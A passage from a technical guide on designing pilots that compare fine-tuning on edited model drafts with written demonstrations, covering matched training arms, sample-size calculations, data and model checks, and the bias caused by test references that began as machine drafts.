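The table below assumes the team kept the drafts. Without them, SFT is the only one of these methods available. It is also the better starting point for independently written demonstrations. No experiment has compared all these methods on edits by people who differed in thoroughness, so each entry is something to test in a pilot against plain SFT.

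| Origin of the draft | Thorough editors | Partial editors |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | SFT on edited and unedited drafts, then the combined loss | Combined loss or an APO loss, with new drafts from the trained model in each round |
| An older or different model, with edits better than the current model's answers throughout | SFT, then the combined loss if the model still makes the drafts' mistakes | SFT to reach the level of the edits, then the combined loss to go beyond it |
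| An older or different model, with edits better only in some respects | Downward push with an anchor and token-level control, plus a separate check on accuracy | New edits of the current model's drafts if affordable; otherwise, written instructions for the preferences the old edits reveal |

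## How to test what edited data has taught a model

A pilot can compare edited answers with answers written from scratch only if the two sets differ in little besides how people produced them. Otherwise, a difference in prompts, contributors or budgets can look like an effect of editing.

### Three arms from one set of prompts

The comparison uses three training sets, or arms: raw drafts, edited drafts and written demonstrations. With 20 people and 2,000 training prompts, a team could run it like this:

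1. Set aside the test prompts first. People who will work on none of the arms write reference answers to some of them, without a model's help.
2. Sample one draft for each training prompt from the base model at temperature 1, and keep every draft.
3. Pick two people at random for each prompt. One edits the draft, and the other writes an answer without seeing it. Each person edits 100 drafts and writes 100 answers, never both for the same prompt.
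4. Keep the same prompts in every arm. An editor who finds a draft hopeless starts again, and the new answer stays in the edited arm with its time counted. Dropping these prompts would remove the cases where writing has the biggest advantage.
5. Fine-tune the same base model on each arm, at least three times with different random seeds.
6. Show judges two models' answers to the same test prompt, unlabelled and in random order. The judges should be people who did none of the writing or editing.

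Berzak and colleagues rotated their annotators in this way. Without rotation, a team that gave the writing to its best people couldn't tell how much of any difference came from the people and how much from the method. However, someone who has just edited fifty drafts may carry the model's habits into the next answer they write. Half the group should therefore write first, so the team can check whether the written answers from those who edited first look more like the drafts.

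Arms matched by number of examples show what one answer of each kind is worth, but a team deciding which method to pay for also needs arms matched by cost. At the HED-IT annotator's rates of 39 edited or 17 written dialogues an hour, editing 2,000 answers takes 51 hours, enough time to write about 870. The team can compare the methods at equal cost without collecting more data by training on a random 870 of its written answers. Raw drafts cost almost nothing, so they only need to be matched by number.

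Each arm may need a different learning rate or number of epochs, so the team should put equal effort into tuning each one, using prompts that aren't in the final test. Dhaipule and colleagues tuned every method separately on validation data. But their margins of error come from five rounds of sampling from a single trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

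Judges should rate accuracy and fluency separately. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a human translation that had lost accuracy through aggressive editing for fluency. Professional translators strongly preferred it to machine output on fluency but preferred neither on accuracy.

Using a language model as the judge costs less than hiring people, but people should check a sample of its verdicts. In Dhaipule and colleagues' Hindi test, fluency improved by 16.5 percentage points according to the model judge, but by 37.3 according to professional translators who judged a subset. Automatic scores can also rank systems in the wrong order. At the 2025 contest of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, one system came first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower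 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

### How many outputs to collect

Suppose one model uses a stock phrase in 56% of its outputs and another in 50%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of outputs it needs from each model is

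$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2464 + 0.25)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}080$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the difference to three points would roughly quadruple the number of outputs needed. A larger difference, such as 70% against 56%, needs about 180 outputs per model.

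Measuring rare behaviours also takes large samples. Distinguishing a refusal rate of 5% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 harmless prompts per model. XSTest has only 250, which is enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 12% but not a much smaller one. Head-to-head judging needs fewer samples. If judges prefer one model 56% of the time, about 540 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from an even split.

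The formula assumes one output per prompt. Five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than one answer to each of five prompts. The formula also covers only the noise from sampling two particular models, not the variation between training runs. If three training runs on the same edited drafts produced the phrase in 52%, 56% and 61% of outputs, a six-point gap between single runs of two arms would be weak evidence that the arms differ, however many outputs the team collected.

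The team should choose its main measure in advance. If it tests twenty phrases and none has really changed, one will still cross the 5% significance threshold on average.

### Checks on the data before training

An average edit rate doesn't show how edits are distributed. A mean of 20% could come from changing a fifth of every answer, or from rewriting one answer in five and leaving the rest alone. The team should plot the whole distribution and report the share of drafts each editor leaves untouched. Because the team assigned the drafts at random, if one editor leaves 70% untouched and colleagues leave 30%, the difference comes from how that editor works rather than from better drafts. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found different edit rates in two groups of editors and suggests that the groups may have had different ideas of what post-editing involves.

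Edit rates are unreliable for very short answers, where one word can be a quarter of the text. For this reason, *LocQE* (2026), a study of short texts from software and websites, replaced TER with a measure of character overlap. It also deducted 20 extra points whenever a reviewer had to correct a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated, because a small edit can fix a serious error. A data team could at least count those corrections separately.

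The next check compares how close each edited answer is to its original draft and to another model's answer to the same prompt. In Dhaipule and colleagues' Hindi data, the average edit rate was 43% from the draft that the editor saw and 52% from a newer model's translation. They reason that the two distances would be about equal if the editors had worked independently of the draft. However, one model may write more like people do, so the team should also measure demonstrations written from scratch against both models as a baseline.

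To measure variety, the team can take the same number of answers from each person, cut them to equal length, and count the distinct openings, examples and main points. Doing this separately for the edited and written arms shows whether a habit comes from the draft or the person. For example, if one contributor ends every answer with a question in both arms, the draft isn't the cause.

### Checks on the trained model

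The team should run each of these checks on the base model too, so that it can tell what training changed.

| Check | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases | Share of outputs with each phrase on a fixed list, next to its share in the drafts and in that arm's training answers |
| Refusal openings | Share of outputs that begin with an apology, separately for harmful and harmless prompts |
| Over-refusal | Full and partial refusals of harmless prompts, with safety filters off |
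| Factual errors | False claims per answer, and true ones too, since a model can reduce its errors by stating less |
| Other abilities | Scores on tests unrelated to the training, such as mathematics, code and other languages |
| Unfamiliar writers | Perplexity on written answers by people absent from the training data |

A fixed list misses habits that nobody expected. The team can look for these habits by comparing word frequencies in half of the test outputs, then check any finding on the other half.

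The team has to plan the last check before training by holding back all the answers by two of the 20 people and a few by each of the other 18. If training makes the model much better at predicting the held-back answers by the 18 but barely better at predicting those by the two, the model has learned its contributors' habits more than the task. The team should test every arm on the same held-back written answers, whereas each HED-IT model had its own test set.

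### Test references that began as drafts

The most misleading mistake is to score models against references that are edited drafts. A model trained on edited drafts then gains points for sharing their wording, even if no test answer was in its training data.

WMT ran into this problem in 2020, although it had told its translation agencies not to start from machine output. In *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) showed that most of the official Czech reference was corrected output from ONLINE-B, one of the competing systems, which the agency later admitted. The researchers hired two more translators and compared ONLINE-B with the contest's best system using BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences with a reference from 0 to 100.

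| Measure | Best system | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, official reference | 35.9 | 41.1 |
| BLEU, first new translation | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| BLEU, second new translation | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| Human rating (0–10) | 7.4 | 5.6 |

The edited reference reversed the ranking of the two systems, even though judges gave it 8.2, well above both. A good edited answer can therefore be a poor reference.

Kloudová and colleagues' detection method takes little work. For each document, they compared the BLEU scores of ONLINE-B and the best system against the suspect reference. ONLINE-B, the weaker system, scored higher in 104 of 130 documents. They then looked for shared mistakes, such as the company name Endeavor misspelled as "Endeavour" in both ONLINE-B's output and the reference. Checking only whether the suspect text resembled other people's translations would have been misleading here, because the raw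 machine output was closer to the two new translations than the edited reference was.

Dhaipule and colleagues' comparison of training methods shows the same bias. Their test segments came from a different period than the training data, but the references were still edits of the older system's drafts. In the table, COMET is a metric trained on human ratings, and the pass rate covers all seven of the model judge's checks.

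| Model | BLEU | COMET | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.4 | 83.6 | – |
| SFT on the edits | 45.8 | 83.7 | +1.8 |
| DPO | 39.1 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 82.9 | +14.9 |

SFT gained 8.4 BLEU points while its pass rate barely moved, and the method with the highest pass rate had the lowest BLEU score. A team that looked only at BLEU would have chosen the wrong model. Copying the references' wording did little to raise SFT's COMET score, but StalePO also had the lowest COMET score.

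Metrics trained on human ratings also offer partial protection when references are machine-translated. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) replaced human references with error-free output from unrelated systems, as a stand-in for edited drafts. BLEU's agreement with human judges on which of two systems was better fell from 73.8% to 64.7%, while COMET's fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%. No system was scored against a reference based on its own output, so BLEU's drop did not come from references favouring the systems that produced them.

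Scoring against edited references also favours leaving the output unchanged. In *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that correct machine translations, every released reference is an edit of the translation being corrected. The uncorrected translation scored higher than every correction system on three of four language pairs. The systems may have been poor, but comparison with these references would also penalize a good correction that the human editor hadn't thought of.

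Editing test references doesn't favor any model when the original text comes from none of the models under comparison. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) reports that correcting human translations made them better references in most cases. Another fair option is to have people correct every model's test outputs without knowing which model wrote them, then compare the edit rates. No model has an advantage because each is judged by the edits to its own outputs.

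References free of machine output are becoming harder to find. WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output, which it had previously banned, and provided no human references for many language pairs. For ten of those pairs, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built references by using automatic quality scores to choose among the outputs of seven models. Its first method chose text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. A language check fixed this, but where the final method had chosen a weaker model's translation, human judges scored some of the references up to 17 points below the best systems.

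In its 2026 evaluation task, WMT began to label each reference as human, post-edited or automatically generated. This is worth copying because anyone using the scores can then allow for the difference.

A team that wants independent references should say so in the instructions and then check. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) forbade its translators to use AI. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025) did the same and warned translators that earlier AI-assisted work had needed redoing.

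Independent references can still be poor. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that human references did not come first in any of the three WMT 2024 contests with detailed error marking, and that between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained an error. When the researchers replaced a name in a reference with a wrong one, even the two most robust metrics scored the same translation higher than with the original reference in about a quarter of cases. Someone should therefore check the names and numbers in test references against a source.

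### Which studies meet which parts of the design

| Study | Arms on the same prompts | Who edited | Trained on each arm? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues | Edited, written | People, in rotation | No | Blind ranking by an annotator who hadn't worked on the sentence |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Raw, edited | People | Yes | Human ratings, plus perplexity on each arm's own dialogues |
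| Scheurer and colleagues (2023) | Raw, edited, written | A model, following people's comments | Yes | Human comparisons |
| Ren and colleagues (2024) | Edited, written | GPT-4 | Yes | Automatic checks of the answers |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Edited, independent | GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the independent answers | Yes | Public benchmarks |
| Dhaipule and colleagues | Edited only | People | Yes | Edited references, a model judge and a human check |

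None of these studies matched its arms by cost, and none trained models on both human edits and independently written answers to the same prompts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues best controlled for the writer's ability, but their design leaves out everything particular to human editors. Scheurer and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes. People would have to revise the drafts themselves, and the writers would have to work without first seeing any machine summaries.
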